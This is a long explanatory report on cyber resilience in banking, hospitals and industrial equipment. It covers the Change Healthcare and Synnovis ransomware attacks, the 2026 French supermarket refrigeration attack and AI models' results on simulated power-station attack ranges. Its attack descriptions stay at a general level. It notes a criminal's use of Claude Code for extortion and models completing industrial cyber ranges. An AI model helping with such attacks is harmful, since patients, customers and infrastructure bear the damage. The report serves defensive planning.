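At 10:00, staff discover an intruder and stop all payments. The bank still has 240,000 payments to send by the end of the day at 18:00. Sending them will take four hours, so the bank has to restart by 14:00. Although the deadline is eight hours away, staff have only four hours to contain the intruder, check the account balances and switch to the backup. If they discovered the intruder at 16:00, they would have one hour.

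The same calculation helps the bank decide when to patch. Taking payments offline for two hours to install an urgent fix is acceptable at 10:00 but would exceed the tolerance at 16:00. Managers would then have to choose between late payments and leaving the flaw unpatched until the evening.

Suppose the intruder has damaged the backup too, and rebuilding from bare metal takes 30 hours. Payments restart at 16:00 on the second day, but by then the bank has two days' worth to send. It will still be 120,000 payments behind at the end of the third day and won't catch up until the fourth. Buying faster equipment would clear the backlog sooner, but shortening the rebuild would help more, because every hour saved also keeps the backlog from growing.

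The bank could reduce the harm by sending its most urgent payments through a partner bank. If staff could send 2,000 an hour from 12:00 to 18:00 on the first day, they would send 12,000, or 5% of those outstanding. The bank would still miss its tolerance, but the payments sent might include house purchases and wages. *FCA impact tolerances*, a guide by the consultancy FD Capital, notes that salaries and pensions are paid at particular times of the month, so the same outage can do much more harm on one day than another. It suggests also tracking the share of payments that the bank can't process.

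Staff facing a deadline may restart too early. If they resume with altered balances, the bank could send money its customers don't have and spread the errors to other banks. Late payments are usually better than wrong ones, so the plan should specify which checks nobody may skip.

### JPMorganChase and a bank with 150 employees

*200 days into the frontier* (2 November 2026), by the technology leaders of JPMorganChase, a Glasswing partner, says that the discovery of flaws and the automation of attacks are moving at "warp speed", but repairs are not. It recommends accepting less risk from old technology, paying to replace it, and making managers openly justify any exceptions. It also challenges the idea that a system is safe because it has run for years without trouble.

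An earlier JPMorganChase post, *Fortifying the enterprise* (2026), lists ten practical actions. A company should know all the software it runs, so that it can find out within minutes whether a new flaw affects it. It should trace a patch from release to installation, look for every approval or queue that causes delay, and create a faster route for urgent patches. It should test that it can fully restore critical systems from backups, and time how long this takes. It should also plan how to work without each of its most important suppliers. JPMorganChase says it has built an AI tool that helps engineers predict, while they are still designing new software, how someone might attack it.

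Both posts are advice to other companies, so they are better evidence of what the bank recommends than of what it has achieved. The April list describes the work as never finished and doesn't show how quickly JPMorganChase installs its own patches.

Most of a bank's servers have no reason to contact the open internet, so the bank can block outgoing connections to every address except a short approved list. JPMorganChase asserts that this alone would have substantially reduced the impact of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, and of the SolarWinds attack, in which spies hid code in a software update. The company offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible because the attackers in both cases generally relied on the victim's machine to contact one of theirs. An attacker can still misuse an approved address, but blocking the rest is fairly cheap and doesn't require knowing which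 flaw the attacker will use.

A small bank could copy that measure but not the whole programme. Keeping one person watching for intruders day and night takes about six employees, allowing for holidays and illness. That would be 4% of the staff at a bank with 150 people. JPMorganChase has more than 320,000 employees, according to its *Future-Ready by Design*, so six would be about one in 53,000. The European Systemic Risk Board says that security licences and dealing with regulators also don't cost proportionately less for a small institution.

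Small banks do have some advantages. They have fewer systems to list and fewer managers to consult before switching something off, and JPMorganChase calls complexity a security risk. They can pay a specialist company to watch their networks, although this adds another supplier shared with other banks. They usually buy their main banking software too, so much of their safety depends on how quickly the seller fixes flaws.

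Like a small hospital, a small bank would therefore probably gain little from direct access to a frontier model. In September, the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review intended particularly for small and medium-sized firms, reported that firms using such models had found the benefit depended less on the model than on the tools, controls and people around it. Without those, a model could produce many findings that were technically possible but hard to check or act on. Some firms in the review were already asking their suppliers how they search for flaws and how soon they deliver fixes. Suppliers would find these questions harder to ignore if 50 small banks asked them together.

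Small banks also have more to lose from public alarm. Before TSB moved its customers to the new system, supervisors warned that a failure could hurt it more than an established bank, because its brand was young. In the European Systemic Risk Board's scenario of attacks on small banks, supervisors have to wind up only one bank, yet customers and credit rating agencies turn against small banks in general. Deposit insurance should calm some of these customers, but it pays out only when a bank fails. It doesn't help customers whose cards have stopped working, some of whom will move their money simply for convenience.

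### Whether any of this has reduced losses

There is no good public evidence yet that any of these measures has reduced banks' losses from attacks using AI. The FCA's review relies on firms' own accounts and gives no figures on losses. The available statistics mostly measure attacks or defensive effort. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a speech that the National Cyber Security Centre had reported over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. Those figures predate Claude Mythos Preview, cover the whole economy, and don't show whether well-prepared organisations suffered less. On defensive effort, Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser increased sixfold after Anthropic announced the model.

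Serious attacks on banks are also too rare for a simple comparison between banks to show whether a protective measure works. If 100 banks adopted a measure that cut their yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%, and 100 similar banks didn't, the first group would average one incident a year and the second would average two. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, even though the measure halved the risk.

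Supervisors could learn more from a flaw that affects hundreds of banks in the same week, as the PHP flaws may have done. They could record how quickly each bank patched it, whether anyone broke in and how long services were down, then compare banks of similar size. EU supervisors already receive reports of major incidents under DORA, but they would also need data from banks that had none. Timed recovery tests would give results sooner because they don't require waiting for an attack, and they would also suit hospitals.

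## Hospitals and their suppliers

Researchers have measured the harm cyber attacks do to patients better than the losses they cause banks, mainly because hospitals and insurers keep detailed records of treatment and deaths. Most of this evidence predates models as capable as Claude Mythos. Two attacks in 2024, on the American payments company Change Healthcare and the London laboratory company Synnovis, show how much damage criminals could do without a frontier model. Each company supplied many hospitals, so hospitals whose own computers still worked went unpaid or had to postpone operations.

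### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors, hospitals and insurers. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, gave Congress the company's account of a cyberattack on Change in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter through a remote-access portal. The portal didn't have multi-factor authentication, which requires both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The intruders moved through the network and copied data. Nine days after getting in, they released ransomware, which scrambled Change's files so the company couldn't use them.

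UnitedHealth didn't yet know how the criminals had got in, so it immediately disconnected Change's data centres. This kept the attack from spreading to other companies, but pharmacists had to submit claims by hand and some small practices struggled to pay their staff. Members of Congress complained that constituents had gone without prescriptions, as Morse reports in *UnitedHealth Group CEO Andrew Witty grilled on Change cyberattack*.

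Engineers rebuilt the systems from scratch, starting with pharmacies. By 7 March, 15 days after the ransomware appeared, 99% of pharmacies could process claims again. By 1 May, medical claims were close to normal across the health system, partly because some doctors had switched to other ways of submitting them, but Change's payment processing was still at 86% of its earlier level. A House committee complained in a statement that the company had not fully restored its services after more than two months (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024).

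Witty decided to pay the $22 million ransom, but the interruption cost far more. UnitedHealth later put the cost of the attack in 2024 at about $3.1 billion and the number of people whose data was affected at about 190 million. By late April of that year, it had provided over $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans to keep hospitals and doctors in business. UnitedHealth owed some of that money anyway and expected to get the loans back, so the sum isn't a loss, but it gives an idea of how much income one supplier's failure can delay.

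### Synnovis

Synnovis is a partnership between the laboratory company SYNLAB and two London hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas', and King's College Hospital. It was testing blood and other samples for more than 2 million people when criminals attacked it with ransomware on 3 June 2024. Senior people who worked on the response told the Health Service Journal that the affected system lacked multi-factor authentication, according to Patient Safety Learning. Beverley Bryant, the trusts' digital chief at the time, said the attack "may not have happened" if the system had used it (Digital Health's *Two-factor authentication may have stopped Synnovis cyber attack*, 2024). A determined group might still have found another way in, though others have said that multi-factor authentication would have prevented the attack.

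The attack affected almost all of the company's computer systems. Blood testing initially fell to 10% of its usual level, according to Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025). A month later, laboratory services were still at 54% of their earlier capacity (Jersey Evening Post's *Thousands of hospital appointments and procedures postponed after cyber attack*, 2024). Emergency departments stayed open, but the two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*.

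The trusts also could no longer check whether a donor's blood suited a particular patient, a step called cross-matching. They had to use O-type blood, which doctors can give to anyone, so a computer failure at one London company contributed to a national shortage.

Synnovis had to rebuild more than 60 core laboratory systems (NHS England, *Update on cyber incident*, 2024). It restored the last of its patient services by late autumn. Working out whose data the criminals had stolen took over a year (Synnovis, 2025). In 2026, another NHS trust confirmed that its patients were among the victims (Scroxton, *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, 2026).

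The ransomware attack on Synnovis caused long-term or permanent damage to the health of at least two patients, moderate harm in at least 11 cases and low harm in more than 120, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025). King's College Hospital later confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result (The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*). This doesn't establish that the patient would have lived if the result had arrived on time.

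The attack cost Synnovis an estimated £32.7 million, more than seven times its 2023 profit of £4.3 million (Digital Health's *Cyber attack cost Synnovis estimated £32.7m in 2024*, 2025). NHS papers seen by Clover (2025) put the damage to NHS finances at £35.7 million, though the two sums may overlap.

Change's pharmacy service recovered in about two weeks, while blood testing in London took months. UnitedHealth had far more money, and specialists from Google, Microsoft and Amazon were on their way the same afternoon. Change could also pass work to its competitors, because a claim is only data. A blood sample has to reach a laboratory while fresh, and the result has to get back to the right patient, so a hospital can't change laboratories as easily. Other laboratories did take over some of the testing for about three months.

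### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Individual cases can't show how many patients would have survived without an attack. To study this statistically, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay combined a list of ransomware attacks on US hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65 (*Hacked to Pieces?*, 2026).

The study looks at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because the attack could not have affected whether they were admitted. It compares their death rate with that of patients whose stay at the same hospital had ended in the previous five weeks. This comparison alone would exaggerate the harm, because sicker patients stay longer, so the people in hospital on any given day are sicker than average. To correct for this, the study makes the same comparison at similar unattacked hospitals in the same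 state but a different region, and subtracts the difference found there. It also adjusts for age, illnesses and type of treatment.

The attacks raised the death rate in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, from a base of about 3.7%, which is a relative increase of 34%. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 37 would normally die, and an attack would add about 13 deaths. Using hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group gave an increase of 1.40 points, or 38%.

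The margin of error on the first estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the true relative increase could be as small as a tenth or larger than a half. The estimate stayed similar without the two largest attacks, though it became less precise. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites Neprash and colleagues' total of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, or about one a month.

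This is good evidence that ransomware kills patients, because hospitals couldn't predict when an attack would come. However, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found no increase in deaths within 30 days in an earlier version of the paper, so some of the patients who died in hospital might have died soon afterwards anyway, perhaps at home, if the attack had not delayed their discharge. The study also can't identify which failure was responsible, such as a late scan or a missed allergy, and it doesn't cover younger patients or attacks on suppliers like Synnovis.

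One study that Straw and colleagues reviewed found no difference in deaths between whole years with and without an attack at the same hospital. But even if deaths rose by a third for three weeks, the year's total would rise by only about 2%, which is easy to miss.

Hospitals also record fewer mistakes during an attack, because staff normally report them through the computers that have stopped working. Straw and colleagues tried to fill this gap by searching health forums on Reddit, where they found 184 posts describing harm to patients. Staff described deaths that happened while they couldn't contact a doctor. Anonymous posts are useful for learning what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

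### Hospitals next door

Ambulances have to go somewhere when a hospital turns them away. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied an attack that disrupted four San Diego hospitals for four weeks in May 2021. They examined two emergency departments nearby that belonged to a different organisation and whose computers worked normally:

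| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time to a brain scan for a suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

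The departments scanned stroke patients as quickly as before, although they had twice as many. Less urgent patients seem to have been affected more, since a 15% increase in patients was enough to make more than twice as many give up and leave.

The study compares only before and after, so a wave of infections or the time of year could explain part of the change. It didn't measure deaths and had no data from the attacked hospitals or the area's other two large hospital groups. Its main finding is still plausible because *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found the same shift of patients to nearby hospitals in California attacks between 2014 and 2020.

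It is less clear whether patients at neighbouring hospitals die as a result. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already admitted. But another study, included in Straw and colleagues' review, examined people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near an attacked one, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. That 4.5% could mean one survivor among 22 patients, so chance may account for some of the fall. Both results could be right, because a crowded emergency department is more dangerous for someone arriving by ambulance than for someone already admitted.

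### Why hospitals repair slowly

A company can add multi-factor authentication without changing any medical equipment. Flaws in the equipment itself are harder to deal with.

A hospital owns its scanners and infusion pumps but usually has to wait for the maker to repair their software, as with the scanner in the earlier example of preparation time, which remained exposed for 34 weeks. A careless change could make a pump give the wrong dose. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected devices to plan how they will find and fix flaws, and to list the software inside. This doesn't help with older devices, such as a scanner bought in 2012.

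Even when a repair is ready, the hospital has to find time to install it. Suppose the installation takes a scanner out of use for three hours. A hospital with two scanners can update them one at a time and still examine stroke patients, but a hospital with only one has to send those patients elsewhere or delay the update until a quiet night. The problem is worst in intensive care, where networked ventilators, monitors and dialysis machines may be keeping patients alive.

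While they wait, hospitals can reduce the danger by putting old devices on a separate network that allows only the connections each device needs. This takes skilled staff. If a hospital cuts a scanner off completely, someone has to carry the images to the doctors on a disc.

Money is the third obstacle. After the Synnovis attack, doctors told the BBC they were using ten-year-old computers running Windows 7, according to Computer Weekly's *Synnovis attack highlights degraded outdated state of NHS IT*. NHS England said it had spent almost £340 million on cyber security since 2017, or roughly £50 million a year for the whole health service. The attack alone cost Synnovis £32.7 million. Saira Ghafur, a doctor and digital health specialist at Imperial College London, thinks health systems around the world are well behind finance, transport and energy in their defences (The Doctor's *Cybersecurity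 cracks in the system*).

### Treating patients with the computers off

Hospitals usually fall back on paper when their computer systems fail, but this works badly if nobody has prepared. Straw and colleagues found reports of cancer specialists reconstructing chemotherapy doses from memory and of laboratories receiving samples with the wrong name. Some junior doctors had trained entirely on computers and struggled with paper charts. Printed forms for prescriptions and test requests are cheap, but staff need to know where they are and how to use them.

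Paper forms also lack the patient information stored on the hospital's computers. The most useful protection is a recent copy of key records, such as medicines, allergies and appointments, on a machine that an intruder on the main network can't reach. If the hospital copies its records every night, staff using the latest copy could give a patient a blood thinner in the evening that a doctor had stopped at nine that morning. Copying every four hours would make such mistakes less likely. Cancer centres also need a record of the radiotherapy each patient has already had. In Israel, one hospital that lost its appointment lists treated whoever arrived, so it was likely to miss patients who needed a check-up but didn't know it.

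Agreements to share patients or tests work well if only one institution is in trouble. Suppose four hospitals each see 300 emergency patients a day, and an attack forces one to send half of them elsewhere. The other three each get 50 more, an increase of 17%. If a flaw in shared software forces two of the hospitals to do this at once, the remaining two each get 150 more, an increase of 50%. Hospitals should therefore check whether their partners depend on the same suppliers. Sending patients elsewhere is also less useful in rural areas. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), another study by Neprash and colleagues, found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther from rural hospitals under attack than from urban ones.

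Hospitals also need a financial plan for attacks. McGlave and colleagues estimated that an attack costs the average US hospital between 0.5% and 1% of its yearly revenue, excluding legal fees and repairs, and most have profit margins of only a few per cent. During the Change attack, UnitedHealth at first underestimated how much help some providers needed because it couldn't see all their claims. A small hospital would be safer with an emergency credit line, or a second company that can process its claims, than with a supplier's promise to lend it money.

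Dameff and colleagues recommend that hospitals in a region rehearse cyber attacks together, as they do natural disasters. Clinicians in San Diego said the disruption was worst in the first two weeks, before anyone had found workarounds. A rehearsal lets staff find some of them when no patient is at risk. Most exercises will need to assume a longer interruption than managers expect, since Bryant advises hospital boards to plan for one lasting three to six months. Managers could use the banks' idea of an impact tolerance and decide how long each service can safely run on paper.

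These recommendations rest mostly on the experience of hospitals that have been attacked. The US National Institutes of Health is giving $2.4 million to a study that may provide better evidence. Neprash's team will survey doctors about what helped them keep treating patients, and will measure the long-term effects of attacks on rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

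### What AI adds

AI has made some attacks on health care easier, though criminals didn't need it to log in to Change Healthcare with a stolen password. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, and threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. The case shows that AI can help one person extort many organisations, but it is weak evidence about attacks that interrupt care, because the criminal didn't lock the victims' files.

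The speed of an attack could matter more to patients. Change Healthcare had nine days to notice its intruders. An AI agent can work day and night, and downloadable models have already taken over small simulated networks without human help. If an attack took two days instead of nine, it could happen entirely over a weekend, and a hospital whose security staff work only on weekdays could miss it.

Attackers can also harm patients without touching their records. Hospital staff have described losing networked laboratory fridges during attacks, which affected the supply of blood products. In autumn 2026, hackers targeted freezers that hold French blood stocks, according to TechRadar's *Cyberattack hits France's critical blood stocks*. Hospitals should have thermometers and alarms that don't depend on the freezers' network.

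### Rules and who follows them

UnitedHealth already required multi-factor authentication throughout the company, and Change Healthcare's own experts had published articles urging health companies to improve their security (Roll Call, *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice*, 2024). In London, Synnovis had security policies and both trusts worked within NHS security frameworks (Shabad, *Why the NHS cybersecurity culture cannot be audited into existence*, 2026). The trusts also part-owned Synnovis, so they should have had more influence over it than most customers have over their suppliers. The board of Guy's and St Thomas' had discussed the risk from suppliers in January 2024, five months before the attack (TechRadar, *London hospital vulnerabilities were known years before cyberattack*).

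No one checked that every login followed the rules. An inspector will learn more by trying to log in remotely with only a password than by asking to see the password policy.

Health authorities began tightening their requirements before Anthropic announced Mythos. In September 2024, the NHS started moving from its own ten data security standards to the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the National Cyber Security Centre also uses for other essential services. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, makes larger hospitals responsible for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers. In January 2025, the European Commission added an action plan for hospitals that included a support centre at the EU's cyber security agency.

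Witty told Congress that UnitedHealth supported compulsory minimum standards, with funding and training for hospitals that need help. In January 2025, the US health department proposed stricter rules, including multi-factor authentication and written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. Change took 15 days to restore its pharmacy service, even with help from some of the world's largest technology companies. A hospital could write a 72-hour procedure and still be unable to carry it out, so regulators would need to see a timed test.

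### Surge capacity for a biological attack

AI could also fill hospitals without affecting their computers, by helping someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Hospitals would then need isolation rooms, protective equipment, oxygen, staff who can move to intensive care, and laboratories that can quickly identify unfamiliar infections. Sending patients to neighbouring hospitals would help only briefly, because an epidemic would soon fill those as well. For example, a hospital might free 100 beds by postponing planned operations. If 25 infected patients need beds in the first week and the number doubles every week, the beds are full in the third week and the hospital is 100 short in the fourth. Spare capacity gains time for vaccines, treatment and measures to slow the spread, but can't replace them. A cyber attack during an outbreak would make the outbreak worse, because staff who can't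 see test results may put infectious patients on a ward with everyone else.

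## The attack on French supermarket refrigeration and the security of industrial equipment

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers misused the operational technology that runs refrigeration in French supermarkets. They left the computers running and used them to heat the food, ruining stock and starting fires. Staff can switch to paper when criminals lock a hospital's files, but this attack did physical damage. No public evidence shows that the hackers used AI, but the attack helps in judging what AI could add because it shows how much damage people can already do to old equipment with ordinary tools.

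### A night of forced defrosting

Supermarket fridges and freezers depend on controllers, small computers that maintain the right temperature and let a technician adjust it remotely. Ice builds up on the cooling coils, so the controller regularly warms them to melt it. The attackers raised the defrost settings so that the controllers overheated the coils. Some units reached 50°C, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Une cyberattaque perturbe les installations frigorifiques de centaines de supermarchés*.

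The first reports listed about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores, about 30 Monoprix stores and several E.Leclerc stores. On 9 November, the French government published its own findings in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), which put the total at about 700 sites and also named Casino, Carrefour and Metro. The other victims included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and several food factories. At least 15 sites had fires. The same attackers interfered with Schneider Electric equipment at small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

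Thierry Cotillard, who runs Intermarché, estimated that one day's losses across France came to tens of millions of euros, according to Novaknown's *Hackers Cooked French Supermarket Fridges Through Controllers Danfoss Stopped Patching Years Ago* (2026). If the total was between €20 million and €50 million, the average site lost roughly €29,000 to €71,000. Early figures from two stores in Haguenau suggest this is about right. Lazzaroni's *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos* (2026) reported that one lost tens of thousands of euros and the other more than €200,000.

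Many of the controllers were made by the Danish company Danfoss, which said the attack had affected a "limited number" of its systems, mostly older products, and had not touched its own network (B.T., *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder*, 2026). *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the attackers also got into controllers sold under the Copeland and Dixell names.

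### The case against Iran

The prime minister immediately asked ANSSI, the national cyber security agency, to take charge. ANSSI helped victims and coordinated with its European counterparts, and the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation the same day (Euronews' *Hundreds of French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* (2026)).

Four weeks later, France accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of ordering the attack and a hacking unit called Shahid Kaveh of carrying it out. CERT-FR gives four pieces of evidence:

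- The attackers' servers had also been probing Schneider Electric equipment, using techniques that the unit has used since at least April.
- The attackers looked for targets with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices that the unit habitually uses.
- A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers.

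Most of these pieces of evidence are weak individually. Anyone can use FOFA, the attack was already international news by 13 October, and a different attacker could have planted the Farsi. The overlap in servers and techniques is more persuasive, though another group could copy the techniques. France's intelligence services contributed to the findings and may know more than they can publish.

*France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the prosecutor has requested international arrest warrants for the unit's leaders and that France wants European sanctions. Iran had not responded by that evening, but it routinely denies such accusations. The warrants and sanctions are unlikely to deter the unit much, since it kept going after the United States offered up to $10 million for information about officers connected to its 2023 attacks on American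 water utilities.

Early news reports did not attribute any of the attack to AI, and CERT-FR doesn't mention AI either. Attackers had carried out similar attacks before models were very good at hacking. In 2022, according to Danfoss, hackers attacked refrigeration at 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 stores in Israel (Security Buzz, *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed*, 2026). The Iranian unit has had scripts for finding and controlling industrial equipment since at least June 2024, and it claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration in the spring of 2026. In August, the trade publication Cooling Post described an Iranian-sponsored attack that had destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food processor. French retailers therefore had some warning, provided the people responsible for their refrigeration followed the trade press.

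On the night of 1 to 2 November, a second wave of attacks used the same method in at least 11 European countries. Danfoss confirmed that its products were involved again (B.T.'s *Danfoss er igen ramt i cyberangreb* (2026)). France's accusation covers only the October attack. A spokesperson for Belgium's cyber security agency said it might never be possible to identify who was behind the second wave.

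### How one weakness became a national event

Controllers from more than one manufacturer failed on the same night, so a flaw in a single product can't explain the whole attack. The more likely common weakness is how people maintain this equipment. *Frigo d'importance vitale* (Doriane, 2026), an analysis for the internet-scanning company ONYPHE, explains that the contractors who install refrigeration often manage the controllers too, outside the store's normal IT security. A contractor who puts the control page directly on the internet can fix a fault from anywhere, without asking the customer's IT staff to set up a secure connection, but anyone else can then find the page too.

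ONYPHE found Danfoss control pages at 6,212 internet addresses in 95 countries, and almost half were in France. Many of the pages sent passwords unencrypted. The number of controllers may be higher or lower, because several can share an address and one address can host several services. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* reports that analysts found more than 1,300 control panels that had been publicly reachable for months, and that 85% of them ran outdated software with known flaws.

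Once an attacker has worked out how to change the defrost setting on one controller, a script can repeat the change on every similar controller that a search engine lists. Doing the same damage in person would have taken 700 visits. France suffered most in October partly because it had so many exposed controllers, whatever political reasons the attackers had for choosing it.

It is less clear how the attackers got past the login page. In August, the security company Claroty had disclosed flaws in a newer Danfoss model that could let someone in without a valid password. Danfoss had released fixes for them in 2025. By the end of October, investigators had not established whether the attackers used these flaws. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by the security company Sekoia, describes the hacked Danfoss systems as unpatched, but no patch was available for many of them. Danfoss said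 most of its affected units belonged to two models, and it had stopped updating one in 2016 and the other in 2021.

It was unclear who was responsible for replacing the old systems. Danfoss said it had long advised customers to update their systems and stop using the old ones. The group that owns Intermarché said Danfoss managed the affected systems and should file the criminal complaint (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). A shopkeeper could reasonably have thought the contractor was handling security, while the contractor thought the shopkeeper was responsible for paying for a new controller.

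### Why industrial equipment is harder to protect than an office computer

An office laptop updates itself and lasts perhaps five years, but a refrigeration controller can run for twenty, and a shop has little reason to replace one that still keeps food cold. If the maker has stopped writing patches, defenders can't use the preparation time they gain from the open-weight lag to patch the controller. Its owner has to replace it or cut it off from attackers. Even when a patch exists, technicians have to test it before installing it, because a faulty update could stop a freezer and spoil the stock.

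Security software would probably not have recognised the French attack, even if such small computers could run it, because defrosting is a normal freezer function and the attackers only had to change a setting that technicians also change. Claroty's researchers have also shown that someone who takes over a Danfoss controller can switch off the cooling while staff still see normal temperatures on the screen.

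Backups also help less, because they can restore a bank's account balances from the day before but not a shop's thawed food. With physical equipment, the damage depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices and intervenes.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

In December 2025, attackers had broken into renewable energy plants, a combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland through similarly exposed, vulnerable devices that connected the sites to the internet. They then released data-erasing software and damaged the remote units that link equipment to its operators. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* describes the result as a loss of view and control, meaning the grid companies could no longer monitor or command the plants remotely.

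Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, counted at least 30 wind and solar farms among the victims. The farms kept generating electricity, and the heat and power plant kept supplying heat to its almost half a million customers. CERT Polska found basic weaknesses, including remote logins without multi-factor authentication and equipment that still had its factory passwords.

The attackers in Poland broke the link between the operators and their equipment, while those in France used such a link to send harmful commands. A wind farm can run for a while without instructions, so losing the link caused little immediate harm, but food in a freezer with harmful settings spoils within hours. Recovery was probably harder in Poland, because a damaged unit needs repair or replacement, while an engineer can correct a setting in minutes.

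### Tests of AI on a simulated power station

Attacking industrial equipment has been harder for AI models than attacking office networks. In AISI's Cooling Tower cyber range, the attacker must complete seven steps to disrupt the cooling of a simulated power station. In March 2026, AISI published results for models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven, and no attempt got beyond the third.

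Claude Mythos Preview also failed when AISI first tested it in April, but it got stuck in the part of the range that resembles an ordinary office network, so the test barely measured its skill with industrial equipment. Later that spring, a newer version of the model became the first to complete the range. Within a few months, models had gone from barely starting the attack to finishing it. Like AISI's other ranges at the time, this one had no defenders trying to stop them.

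Downloadable models have since caught up with Mythos Preview at attacking office networks. AISI's December tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro don't show whether it could also disrupt a power station, but a utility would be unwise to assume that it couldn't.

The security company Finite State tested whether AI can find flaws in refrigeration controllers. It gave its AI system the software from a vulnerable Danfoss model, without the source code or any hint of what to look for. Within hours, the system found two of the three flaws that Claroty had described. Finite State confirmed one in a laboratory and the other only by reading the code, and it didn't carry out a complete attack. The result suggests that searching old industrial software for flaws no longer requires weeks of a specialist's time, although finding flaws that were already public is weaker evidence than finding new ones.

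The French attack was probably much easier than AISI's test, because hundreds of the controllers were directly reachable from the internet. AI could make such attacks more common by helping people learn unfamiliar equipment. Pumps, freezers and turbines from different makers work differently, and until now an attacker has had to study each one. If a model can read the manuals and write the scripts, a small group could attack a dozen brands, and using an obscure brand would offer less protection.

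### The blood service that lost nothing

The best evidence about defences comes from the November attacks, which affected three sites of France's national blood service. The attackers set its cold rooms to heat to 110°C, according to Sekoia. The service's monitoring and alarms quickly revealed the change. Staff regained control of some rooms, shut down the equipment in others and moved the products elsewhere. *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026) reports that no blood was lost.

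The comparison with the supermarkets is imperfect, because the blood service had only three sites, somewhere else to put its stock, and three weeks' warning from the October attack. But its case shows that an institution can suffer the same intrusion and avoid the loss if someone notices in time.

An alarm has to be independent of the controller, since an attacker who can change the settings may also be able to falsify the readings or turn off the controller's own alarm. A separate thermometer that calls somebody's phone would do. Suppose this costs a shop €600 a year and would save €40,000 of food in an attack. It is then worth buying for that purpose alone if the chance of an attack is above 1.5% a year. It would also catch ordinary breakdowns, which are far more common. The shop also has to make sure that somebody answers the phone at night and knows what to do, which is harder than installing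 the alarm.

### Limits that software can't change

A thermal cut-out is a switch that disconnects a heater when it gets too hot. It needs no network connection, so a hacker can't change its setting. A cut-out set to 30°C would have kept the coils from reaching 50°C. It wouldn't have saved the frozen food, which thaws well below 30°C, but it might have prevented some of the fires. The part is cheap, though a technician has to fit and test one in every unit. If the cut-out triggers too early, it interrupts normal defrosting and ice builds up.

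Larger machines have similar protection, such as a valve that releases steam when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. Engineers sometimes replace these devices with software because it is cheaper and easier to adjust, but the saving is less worthwhile if an attacker can also change the software.

Staff also need a way to run the equipment without its controller. In the French attack, the simplest response was to cut the power to the heaters, because a closed freezer warms much more slowly when it is switched off than when it is being heated. A basic thermostat with a manual switch would be better, since it could keep the food cold until a technician arrived. If a contractor has 20 technicians for 300 stores, and each technician can reset four stores a day, the last stores would wait almost four days. Manual controls would save most of that wait, but the shop has to pay for them and train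 its staff to use them, including the night shift.

### Taking controllers off the internet

Alarms and cut-outs limit the damage once an attacker has got in, but removing the control pages from the public internet would probably have prevented most of the French losses. CERT-FR found that the attackers searched for targets with FOFA, a search engine that lists only equipment reachable from the internet. Danfoss said that the Israeli stores attacked in 2022 lacked an adequate firewall or private connection.

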